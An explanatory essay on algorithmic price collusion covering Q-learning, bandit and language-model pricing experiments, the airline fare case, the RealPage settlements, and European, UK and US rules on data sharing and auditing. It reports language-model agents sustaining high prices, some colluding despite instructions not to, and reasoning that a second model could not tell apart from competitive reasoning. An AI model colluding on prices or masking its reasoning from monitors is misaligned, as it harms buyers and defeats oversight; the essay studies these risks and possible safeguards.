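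The number of permitted prices also matters. With 200 prices instead of 15 and the same amount of training, the average price was only 23 percent of the way up. Real sellers can choose from far more than 15 prices, and Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

High prices that agents learn with one partner can fail to carry over to another, and seeing the rival's price can make this worse. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and co-authors found that agents that tracked only their own last price kept prices high even with an unfamiliar partner. An agent that sees its rival's price can adapt too closely to that particular rival.

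### High prices without seeing the rival

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies agents that have no information that a rival exists. The agents are bandit algorithms, which track the average profit from each action but do not distinguish between situations. Each agent chooses between a high and a low price in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and observes only its own profit. Because it has no record of its rival's choices, it cannot punish them.

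Such agents can still settle on the high price. Suppose that whichever price shop A charges, shop B happens to charge the same one in a share m of those rounds. Given the two shops' payoffs, the high price earns A an average of 2m − (1 − m), or 3m − 1, and the low price earns 3(1 − m). The high price therefore looks better whenever m is above 2/3.

If both agents choose at random and independently, m is 1/2. The high price earns 0.5 on average and the low price 1.5, so both learn to charge the low one. If both run the same deterministic program, they always make the same choice, and m is 1. The high price earns 2 and the low price 0, so both settle on the high one. Each agent's averages are correct, but neither has learned what it would earn by undercutting alone.

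Douglas and colleagues call this naive collusion and find that it depends on how long the randomness lasts:

| How the agents experiment | Long-run result when both use the method |
|---|---|
| At random, at a constant rate for ever | Low prices |
| At random at first, then less and less | Sometimes high prices |
| By a fixed rule without randomness | High prices |

The middle row includes agents that try both prices at random for a set number of rounds and then commit to the better one. If they experiment for a single round, both commit to the high price one time in four. With the shops' payoffs, Douglas and colleagues' approximation implies that this chance halves with roughly every twelve extra rounds. But a seller who cares only about its own results has little reason to experiment for ever, since in a stable market the random prices keep costing it money.

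Hansen, Misra and Pai reached a similar result in 2021 with a fuller model of a market. Their two agents used UCB, a bandit method that favours prices with high average profits and prices the agent has tried too rarely to judge. According to Bichler and colleagues, the agents sometimes explored in step and ended up with prices above the competitive level. Douglas and colleagues add that this outcome was sensitive to noise in the profits the agents observed. Noise makes it harder for two agents to stay in step because each observes a different random error.

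*Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can sustain prices above the competitive level with strategies that involve no punishment, even when they observe the public prices. It also describes an experiment by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which prices depended on how the agents updated. Agents that learned only from the prices they had charged could hold prices close to the monopoly level, while agents that also worked out what other prices would have earned set competitive prices.

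To work out those missed profits, a seller needs to know what its rival charged and how buyers respond. In that experiment, better-informed agents should have helped buyers, because the agents could calculate that undercutting would be profitable, much as in the deviation effect.

Learning agents can therefore reach high prices without seeing each other's prices, and Douglas and colleagues warn that preventing algorithms from using competitors' prices may not prevent high prices. Whether this counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against conflating high algorithmic prices with collusion, although it uses "algorithmic collusion" to refer to the outcome alone. The bandit agents neither observe nor react to each other, so they are not tacitly colluding, but their customers still pay the high prices.

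### Language-model agents with unequal data

Language models can reason about a rival before playing any rounds, so results from Q-learning may not apply to them. Keppo and colleagues varied what such agents could see and used a model to predict the effect.

In their model, each seller has a monitoring precision, ρ, between 0 and 1. If a seller undercuts, its rival detects the cut with a probability equal to the rival's ρ. Both sellers follow the grim trigger and there are no false alarms, so ρ is the detection rate q with ε = 0, except that the two sellers can have different rates. A seller keeps to the high price if

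δ ≥ gain/(gain + ρ × loss),

where the gain is the one-time profit from undercutting, the loss is the difference between the high-price and competitive profits, and ρ is the rival's precision. With the shops' payoffs this is 1/(1 + 2ρ). Suppose A detects every cut and B detects one in four. B then needs a δ of 1/3, because A would catch it. A needs a δ of 2/3, because B would miss three cuts in four. The better-informed seller is the one more tempted to cheat.

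The collusive price holds only if both sellers are patient enough, so whether it holds depends on the lower of the two precisions. If A also detected only one price cut in four, each seller would need a δ of 2/3. In the model, hiding data from both sellers therefore weakens collusion exactly as much as hiding it from one.

The experiment used the market of the 2020 Q-learning study. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In each round, the instructions gave each agent its cost, its discount factor of 0.95, its last plan and up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits. They also listed the rival's past prices, except for the agent with less data. They did not include the demand formula. Each run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each version of the experiment had ten runs.

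Two patient agents with equal data settled at about 1.80, 22 percent above the competitive price. When one agent could not see its rival's prices, the average price fell to 1.58, 7 percent above the competitive price. In a typical run, the agent with less data held its price at 1.60. The other tried 1.65 early on, got no response, tested lower prices and settled at 1.55.

The direction of the change matches the model, but the size is harder to explain. Under the demand formula, two sellers who both charge 1.80 earn 0.327 each per round. The best undercutting price, about 1.61, earns 0.363 for one round, but a return to competition then costs the seller 0.104 in each later round. At a δ of 0.95, the threat of that loss deters undercutting even if the rival detects only one cut in fifty.

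The agent with less data could have done much better, because it could detect a rival's price cut from its own sales. When both charge 1.60, a rival's cut to 1.55 lowers the agent's sales by about 9 percent, and the experiment has no random demand that could cause such a drop. According to the model, the pair could have stayed at 1.80. The agents' written reasons suggest that they never reached a common high price, because the one with less data did not follow when the other raised its price.

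They repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each version five times. The table also shows the share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing that the sellers would earn if both charged the average price, calculated from the demand formula.

| Pair | DeepSeek-R1: average price | Share of extra profit | GPT-5-mini: average price | Share of extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient, equal data | 1.80 (+22%) | 91% | 2.31 (+57%) | 14% |
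| One patient, one not | 1.62 (+10%) | 49% | 2.00 (+36%) | 96% |
| Both patient, unequal data | 1.58 (+7%) | 36% | 2.09 (+42%) | 83% |

Unequal data lowered prices in both models, but the effect on sellers differed. GPT-5-mini agents with equal data charged far more than a monopolist would and lost so many sales that they earned little more than under competition. With unequal data, their prices were closer to the monopoly price of 1.92, so buyers paid less and sellers earned several times as much profit above the competitive level.

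These agents were also poor at competing. Two GPT-5-mini agents told to care only about the present charged about 1.05, barely above cost. Either could have immediately more than tripled its profit by charging about 1.33. The threshold for δ assumes sellers who notice such gains, so it predicts poorly how these agents respond to information.

Keppo and colleagues compared pairs in which both agents had full data with pairs in which only one did, so they tested the effect of unequal data. They never ran a pair in which neither agent saw the other's prices. They conclude that limiting competitors' access to each other's data could curb collusion, and they see this as support for the US government's case against RealPage. The conclusion follows from their model but goes beyond their experiments. The bandit agents had equal data and could not observe each other, and some still reached high prices.

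### When visible prices are not enough

In other versions of the experiment, agents failed to coordinate even though they could see every price. Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language-model agent with a trained Q-learning agent whose table recorded both agents' last prices. The two never settled within 1,000 rounds. Prices ended about 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learning agent's table was frozen and 8 percent above it when the agent kept learning. The language model's written reasons included keeping the market stable, but the Q-learning agent's prices kept jumping.

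A difference in size did not have this effect. A 32-billion-parameter agent paired with a 14-billion-parameter one took more than twice as long to settle as two large agents, but their average price of 1.78 was almost as high.

Agents took longer to agree on a price when there were more sellers. Three agents settled at 2.00, exactly the price a monopolist with three products would charge, and four settled at 1.63. Five did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and their lowest price at the end averaged about 1.51. Even that was about 15 percent above the competitive price for five sellers, which is about 1.31 by Keppo and colleagues' demand formula. They report a gap of only 3 percent because they compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

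Visible prices may hinder coordination between language models. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares several ways of deploying such agents and finds that prices end near the monopoly level in some and at the competitive level in others. The competitive set-ups include some in which the agents see their rivals' prices and also read a summary of past prices. Either feature, or the combination, could be responsible. For example, a summary may leave out the round in which a rival tried to raise the price.

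In the same experiments, agents facing simple undercutting programs kept prices above cost by setting a high price for the program to follow. This strategy requires a rival that reacts to the agent's price, but the agent does not have to make threats.

Changing an agent's instructions or memory can matter more than changing what it sees of the market. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, two patient agents with equal data charged about 1.04 instead of 2.31. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied language-model agents that check each other's work rather than set prices, and found that wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every case.

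### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

In laboratory experiments, pricing agents meet the same rival thousands of times in a market that never changes. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), by contrast, studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Bichler and colleagues report that in local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent when both adopted it. Stations with no local competitor saw no change. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software.

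These comparisons rule out the simplest explanation that doesn't involve collusion, which is that the software was just better at judging what drivers would pay. If that were the cause, a station without competitors should have gained too. The rise appeared only where two programs competed, which suggests that it came from how they responded to each other.

The evidence is limited because the researchers had no record of which stations used the software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Stations also chose whether to adopt, so adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways.

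The study provides little evidence about the effect of visibility itself, because Germany's price database made every station's prices available to its rivals both before and after adoption. The software changed what stations did with that information. A pair of programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or to move in step as the bandit agents do. A station could also have expected undercutting to win no customers, since its rival's software would match the cut within minutes. All three mechanisms would raise margins where both competing stations had adopted the software and leave them unchanged at a station with no competitor.

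## Rules on who may see what

Germany's fuel database shows every station's current price to drivers and rival stations. The government could instead have made stations report only to the competition authority, published regional averages, or released the prices a month late. Any of these rules would have given pricing software less information to react to, but would have made it harder for drivers to compare current prices.

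### Four choices about disclosure

The writer of a disclosure rule must decide who may see a record, how detailed it is, how old it must be, and whether it may include plans as well as past actions. The table shows the effects of restricting each of these.

| Restriction | Effect on collusion | Cost to legitimate cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals may not see the record | Weakens the monitoring effect, but also the deviation effect | Firms that are both rivals and trading partners cannot check each other's work |
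| The record shows only totals | Weakens the monitoring effect, because nobody can tell who deviated, but also the deviation effect | Partners have to punish honest agents along with the cheat |
| The record appears late | Weakens the monitoring and coordination effects | A cheat can exploit its partners until the record appears |
| The record leaves out plans | Makes it harder for sellers to settle on a price | Partners cannot plan around each other, and buyers get less warning of changes |

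Restricting who can see a record matters only if it contains something that rivals can't see elsewhere. The two shops whose agents can hand out discount codes in an unlogged chat need a δ of 0.71 to hold a high price, but they would need only 0.33 if the chats were logged and each shop could read the other's log. Hiding a log of list prices would change nothing, because the rival can look those prices up.

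Sellers who see only industry totals will have trouble detecting a price cut. Suppose ten sellers each sell about 100 units a month, give or take 10, and one cuts its price and takes 30 units from the others. A list of individual sales would show its sales jump to 130, three times the normal variation. The industry total wouldn't change, and each rival would lose only about 3 units, which it would probably attribute to chance. Totals may still be enough for a cartel whose members can detect intruders in other ways, as they were for several European cartels.

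The threat of punishment can sustain collusion even when sellers see each other's prices after a long delay. In the model of identical goods, n sellers who notice a price cut after T rounds can hold the monopoly price if δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n. At an interest rate of 1 percent a month, δ is about 0.99 and δ¹² is about 0.887, so up to eight sellers could collude even if they learned of price cuts only from year-old data, provided they expected to stay in the market. Delay weakens the coordination effect more, because sellers can learn little about this month's demand from last year's figures.

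Announcing plans helps sellers settle on one of the many prices they could sustain. With the shops' payoffs, a shop that raises its price alone loses 1 in every round until the other follows. If it can announce an increase for next month and withdraw it when the other shop does not match it, it loses nothing by trying.

### Fares that nobody could buy

American airlines used this method, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994). The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the airlines owned, collected fares from almost every US airline and sent them to the airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. An airline could attach a first ticket date to a fare, when it would go on sale, or a last ticket date, when the sale would end. Footnote codes marked fares with the same dates.

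The government sued ATP and eight airlines in December 1992. It alleged that the airlines had negotiated more than fifty agreements through the system between April 1988 and May 1990. A fare increase typically went through these steps:

1. One airline filed higher fares on certain routes with a first ticket date in the future.
2. The others filed the same fares with the same date, or made a counterproposal with different fares or routes.
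3. The airlines kept postponing the date until all the significant ones agreed. If one held out for a smaller increase, the others filed low fares on routes that mattered to it and offered to remove them if it gave in.
4. On the agreed date, all the fares went up.

The shared codes also linked a punishment to the original offence. Airlines changed fares on thousands of routes, so without this link a rival could mistake a punishment for a new price cut and retaliate against it. The same problem arises whenever a record shows a refusal but not the reason for it.

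In April 1989, American offered discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta then offered them on all its flights there. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only days away. It also filed the same fares, with the same code and date, between Delta's hubs in Dallas and Atlanta. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew its Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. A return ticket between Dallas and Chicago then cost many travellers up to 138 dollars more.

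An economist estimated that a single agreement had cost travellers at least 11 million dollars on 29 of the 400 routes it affected. The airlines settled without a trial, so no court tested these claims.

United and USAir accepted a judgment that became final in November 1993. The other six airlines and ATP agreed to nearly the same terms, which the court entered on 10 August 1994, according to the case page for the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. American Airlines [2004]*. For ten years, the judgments barred the airlines from publishing first ticket dates or using codes to link fares on different routes. The airlines could publish a last ticket date if they advertised it to likely customers, and could match another airline's fare that had one. They could also discuss rising prices in general terms, but not give amounts or dates for particular routes.

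Current fares stayed public, and each airline could consider its rivals' public fares when setting its own. The judgment also barred ATP from sending fare changes to airlines before sending them to the travel agents' systems, and from updating airlines more often than at least one of those systems updated its own data.

This judgment is aimed more at coordination than at monitoring. The Department of Justice accepted that airlines would still quickly detect each other's fare cuts, and that some coordination was inevitable in such a market. It wanted airlines to risk losing customers whenever they proposed a fare increase. In August 2004, four days before the judgment's ten-year term ended, the government asked the court to hold American in contempt and, on the same day, filed a proposed settlement with the airline. The final settlement is dated that September.

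### What RealPage may do with landlords' data

The RealPage case concerns data that renters never saw. RealPage licenses software to landlords that recommends rents. According to the government, the company trained and ran it on private data from competing landlords, including signed rents, discounts and occupancy. As alleged, the software resembles the shared pricing algorithm that Sugaya and Wolitzky analyse.

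The government sued in August 2024. The terms in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treat three uses of landlords' data differently:

| Use of data | Other landlords' private data | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Banned, apart from a narrow exception for buildings with too little data of their own | Allowed |
| Training the software | Allowed if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease | Allowed |
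| Showing it to a landlord | Banned, whatever its age and even if it is anonymous or a total | Allowed |

The software may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, even in training. Private rent data may be used to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew a lease after receiving an offer.

The exception covers a building that has no comparable data from another building with the same owner. Until the building has two years of its own data, the company may use another landlord's data from outside the metropolitan area. It may not use that data for other, unrelated landlords in the building's area. A new landlord can therefore get a recommendation based on data that is not also used for its local competitors.

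The calculation for eight sellers suggests that the 12-month limit would be a weak safeguard on its own. The ban on showing landlords the data at any age complements it by preventing them from using old data to identify who cut rents. The age limit mainly stops the software from fitting recommendations to rivals' current conditions. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes both aims, which are to keep sensitive information out of rent-setting and to end practices that align prices among competing landlords.

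Under the terms, if the software limits how far a recommended rent can move in a day, the percentage limit must be the same for increases and decreases. The company may not make recommendations hard to reject, or pay landlords or its own staff to get them accepted. At its user meetings, it may not discuss pricing strategies or market trends based on private data.

The boundary between public and private data is less clear than it appears in the table. Public data include asking rents on a website and whatever a landlord tells "any natural person who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter". A software agent is not a natural person, so whether a quote it receives is public would depend on whether the public could readily get the same information. The Department of Justice added in its terms for another landlord, Willow Bridge, that a paid subscription does not by itself make data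 non-public.

### Where the RealPage cases stand

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Accounts differ on whether the settlement also covered the states' claims. The summary in MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) includes them, but the North Carolina attorney general's office confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's own case was still active.

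The government has pursued landlords too. On 2 March, the US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina issued its *Final Judgment* (2026) against Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords. On 6 July, the Department of Justice filed a proposed judgment agreed with Willow Bridge.

Renters brought separate claims in Tennessee. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, the court gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. The payments will reflect estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the market. These estimates are used to divide the money and are not court findings.

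Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the lawsuit as settled, though renters' claims against RealPage and the landlords that have not settled continue. No court has ruled on the renters' allegations, so the settlements do not establish how much the software raised rents. They also bind only the companies that signed them.

### How European law assesses an exchange

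The European Union has general rules on information exchange between competitors. Article 101 of its founding treaty bans agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. The European Commission explains how it applies this ban in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

Under the guidelines, the first question is whether the information is commercially sensitive, meaning that it reduces uncertainty about how a competitor will act. If competitors tell each other what they intend to charge, the Commission will normally treat the exchange as a restriction "by object", which is unlawful without proof that prices rose. For other exchanges, it compares competition with what it would have been without the exchange. An exchange is riskier in a stable market with few sellers, and when the data are recent, shared often and specific to individual firms.

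Totals and old data are much less likely to cause concern. The guidelines set no general age at which data become harmless, because this depends on the market, for example on how often firms renegotiate prices. The RealPage terms use a fixed 12 months, which is easier to check but may be too long or too short for other industries.

Information is genuinely public only if competitors and customers can all get it equally easily. ATP's data would have been doubtful by this standard, because airlines bought or wrote programs that sorted every proposed change by route and code, while travel agents saw one route at a time and no codes. A log raises the same problem if any buyer could read it in principle but only rivals' software could interpret it.

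Firms can break the rules by receiving information as well as by sending it. The Commission may presume that a firm took a competitor's disclosure into account unless the firm distances itself from it or reports it. An exchange can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm, customers get a fair share of those benefits, and a less restrictive exchange could not achieve them. For example, competing firms may need to share fraud warnings or safety data, but this rarely requires them to share planned prices.

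In the Eturas case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking platform capped discounts at 3 percent for the agencies that used it. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the agencies could be liable if they knew of the cap, even without an explicit agreement. If an agent reads a notice and acts on it, that could raise the question of whether the agent's owner is liable too, because under the guidelines a firm is responsible for the algorithms it uses.

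In 2016 the Commission also made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding price intentions, which they had used to signal price increases. As in the airline case, customers had received the announcements too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the Commission's action as a way to prevent collusion by redesigning a market instead of imposing fines.

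### What authorities expect of AI agents

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a paper on agentic AI, meaning software that acts with some independence, that warns of "agentic collusion". According to Mondaq, the concern is that dealings between competing firms' agents may reduce the pressure to compete. In a separate post on pricing algorithms, the authority describes four routes to coordinated prices:

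- Firms agree to fix prices and use software to carry out and police the agreement. Two sellers of posters on Amazon did this with repricing software, as the authority found in 2016.
- Competitors use the same algorithm or data service, which passes sensitive information between them. The authority opened an investigation of hotel chains in February 2026 over data shared through such a service.
- Algorithms react to rivals so predictably that sellers have little reason to undercut each other.
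- Advanced systems learn to coordinate by themselves while trying to maximise profit.

The last two routes may involve no agreement, in which case the usual ban does not cover them. British law also allows market investigations, in which the authority can impose remedies without proving wrongdoing, including ordering a company to sell part of its business. The authority could therefore change what competing agents see in a market where prices were high but nobody had broken the law.

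In *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, looked at the companies that supply agents. The opinion's summary describes agents that can plan tasks and coordinate with other agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the global market in May 2026. In France, agents already recommended products, but services that let them make purchases were not yet available.

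The high market share matters for disclosure because competing sellers are likely to run agents from the same supplier, which might then hold logs from several sellers in one market. The logs would do no harm if the supplier kept them separate, but combining them to improve prices would come close to what the government alleged against RealPage.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. A firm may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coerce another firm into adopting the recommended price. The law covers public as well as private data, so it is broader in this respect than the RealPage terms, but it does not ban ordinary reactions to a rival's posted price.

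California's law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, since plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) supports this change but argues that antitrust law still depends too much on evidence of intent. It proposes requiring firms to show that their agents compete before the agents can set prices.

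The main legal objection to that proposal is that people may lawfully watch a rival's prices and respond, so a stricter rule for software would be unfair to machines. The paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people partly because it is hard to achieve and hard to prove. If software makes it easy, that reason weakens. But a presumption against every such agent would also apply to agents that lower prices, and the evidence that agents usually collude comes from simplified markets.

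### Sending logs to auditors but not to rivals

Giving logs only to an auditor would be one way to keep their benefits without helping cartels. Rivals would have to rely on public prices and their own sales, while the auditor could compare what every agent saw, sent and charged.

Auditors are best placed to find direct evidence. They could see that two agents exchanged messages about prices, that one read another's private data, or that a supplier used one seller's records to advise another. They could also screen prices for patterns. Idowu and colleagues report that electricity market regulators look for unusually close bids, and that the spread of bids and the pattern of firms taking turns to win help identify cartels in public procurement.

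Screens for collusion raise many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 local markets, 50 of which are collusive, with a test that flags 80 percent of the collusive markets and 10 percent of the others. It flags 40 collusive markets and 95 competitive ones, so only about 30 percent of the flags are correct. The auditor then needs the logs and code to tell which of the flagged markets are collusive.

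With the code, the auditor can simulate a rival's price cut and see how an agent responds. But retaliation alone does not prove collusion, because the Q-learning agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cut their prices after a rival's increase. Agents can also charge high prices with a familiar partner and low ones with a stranger, so a test against a standard opponent may miss the high prices. The auditor would have to test the agents together, with the histories they had when they set the prices.

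The agents' written reasons are weaker evidence. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, pricing agents built on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude even when instructed not to. The researchers could also steer the agents' reasoning towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and a second language model that read the reasoning could not tell the two apart. By contrast, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's prices fell close to cost when they told it to avoid collusion. An auditor therefore can't assume that an instruction not to collude works, or that innocent-sounding reasoning proves that it did.

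Agents may not behave differently when they know about the auditor. In a 2026 experiment, telling agents they were monitored reduced collusion only marginally. A fine gives a firm a stronger reason to change its agent's instructions or replace the agent. Idowu and colleagues point out that tracing a collusive outcome to a particular agent can be hard, and that a developer can alter an agent slightly and release it as a new one. The log should therefore record which version of an agent set each price and who operated it.

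An auditor could also give firms a reason to report each other. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for agents, under which the first to leave a collusive arrangement and hand over its logs escapes punishment. The rule would work for tacit collusion only if the law punished it, which it often does not.

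### Who holds the logs, and what happens if they leak

The RealPage terms are an example of how auditor access can work. The court appoints a monitor whom the government selects and the company pays. The monitor can interview staff and inspect the software's code, as well as documents that show how the company trains its models and whether it uses private data. The monitor serves for three years, with a possible 18-month extension, and reports to the government every year.

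The monitor and the government may not share what they learn, except within the executive branch, in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. If someone demands the material through a court, the monitor must warn the government and the company before releasing it. These limits resemble the EU rule that lets an authority request the logs of high-risk AI systems. But the monitor supervises one company whose conduct the government has already challenged, while a general scheme would have to collect logs from thousands of firms that nobody suspects.

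Who holds the data matters as much as the rules on access. An industry body would understand the records best, but it could also help its members collude. The airlines owned ATP, and the copper tube cartel sent its sales figures to a statistical bureau. An auditor that also sold pricing advice would be in RealPage's position, holding competitors' private data while advising them on prices. A safer arrangement is for each firm to keep its own logs, protected against later changes, and for the auditor to request them. A single leak from the auditor would then expose less data, but the auditor would have to trust firms to have recorded everything.

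Even occasional leaks would help a cartel. In the example of the unlogged discount codes, q is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. Suppose the shops kept chat logs for an auditor, and a leak showed both shops the true record in one round out of five. Then q would rise to 0.6 and ε would fall to 0.16, which would lower the required δ from 0.71 to 0.58. Sending logs to the auditor late would make a leak less useful to the shops, but it would also delay the discovery of collusion.

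Agents also need some access to the log to sustain useful bargains, because an agent can't punish a breach that only the auditor can see. The simplest solution is to let each agent see the entries about its own deals while the auditor sees everything. Where partners change often, the auditor could publish a label showing whether an agent is in good standing, similar to the labels in Kandori's theory, without showing the log behind it.

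An auditor should withdraw an agent's label of good standing when the agent fails to deliver what it promised, because this protects honest traders. If an agent could also lose the label for departing from a recommended price, the auditor would be enforcing a cartel. That risk is greatest when the members of a trade association write the rules.

### When hiding prices hurts buyers

The usual objection to these limits is that buyers need information too. Customers cannot find the cheapest seller if prices are secret, and German drivers paid less after the fuel database opened. Idowu and colleagues note that transparency in public contracts also helps fight corruption. Hiding the winning bid from rival builders would also hide it from taxpayers, unless the government published it later.

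A rule can often avoid this problem, because sellers collude through details that buyers don't use or never see. In the airline case, the Department of Justice examined whether ticket dates protected travellers from sudden fare increases and found that the dates were wrong 54 percent of the time. In 28 percent of cases, a fare stayed on sale for at least 15 days after its last ticket date, and in 13 percent the airline withdrew it early. Travellers lost little when the dates disappeared, and they could still see every fare on sale.

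The reply is also strong for RealPage, since renters could not see other tenants' signed rents or buildings' occupancy figures, though they can still compare asking rents. Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors, made a narrower change after workers accused it of helping to hold down wages. In a settlement that a US judge approved in March 2026, it agreed to remove certain plant-level data from its reports.

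The reply fails when buyers and sellers need the same figure, such as a current pump price. A regulator then has to estimate whether buyers will use it more than sellers will, and the evidence on published prices varies by market. The regulator can at least give both sides the data at the same time and in an equally usable form, as the ATP judgment did for timing. It should also be wary of cutting off only one seller, since petrol prices in Melbourne rose after Coles lost quick access to its rivals' prices.

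Software could change what information is useful to buyers. The government's argument about ATP relied partly on travel agents being unable to sort thousands of fare changes as the airlines did. A buyer's software agent could sort them easily and might use a reliable ticket date to decide whether to buy now or wait. Publishing such dates would be worthwhile if sellers had to honour them. The airlines could change or ignore theirs at will, so the dates were useful for negotiating with rivals but nearly useless to travellers.
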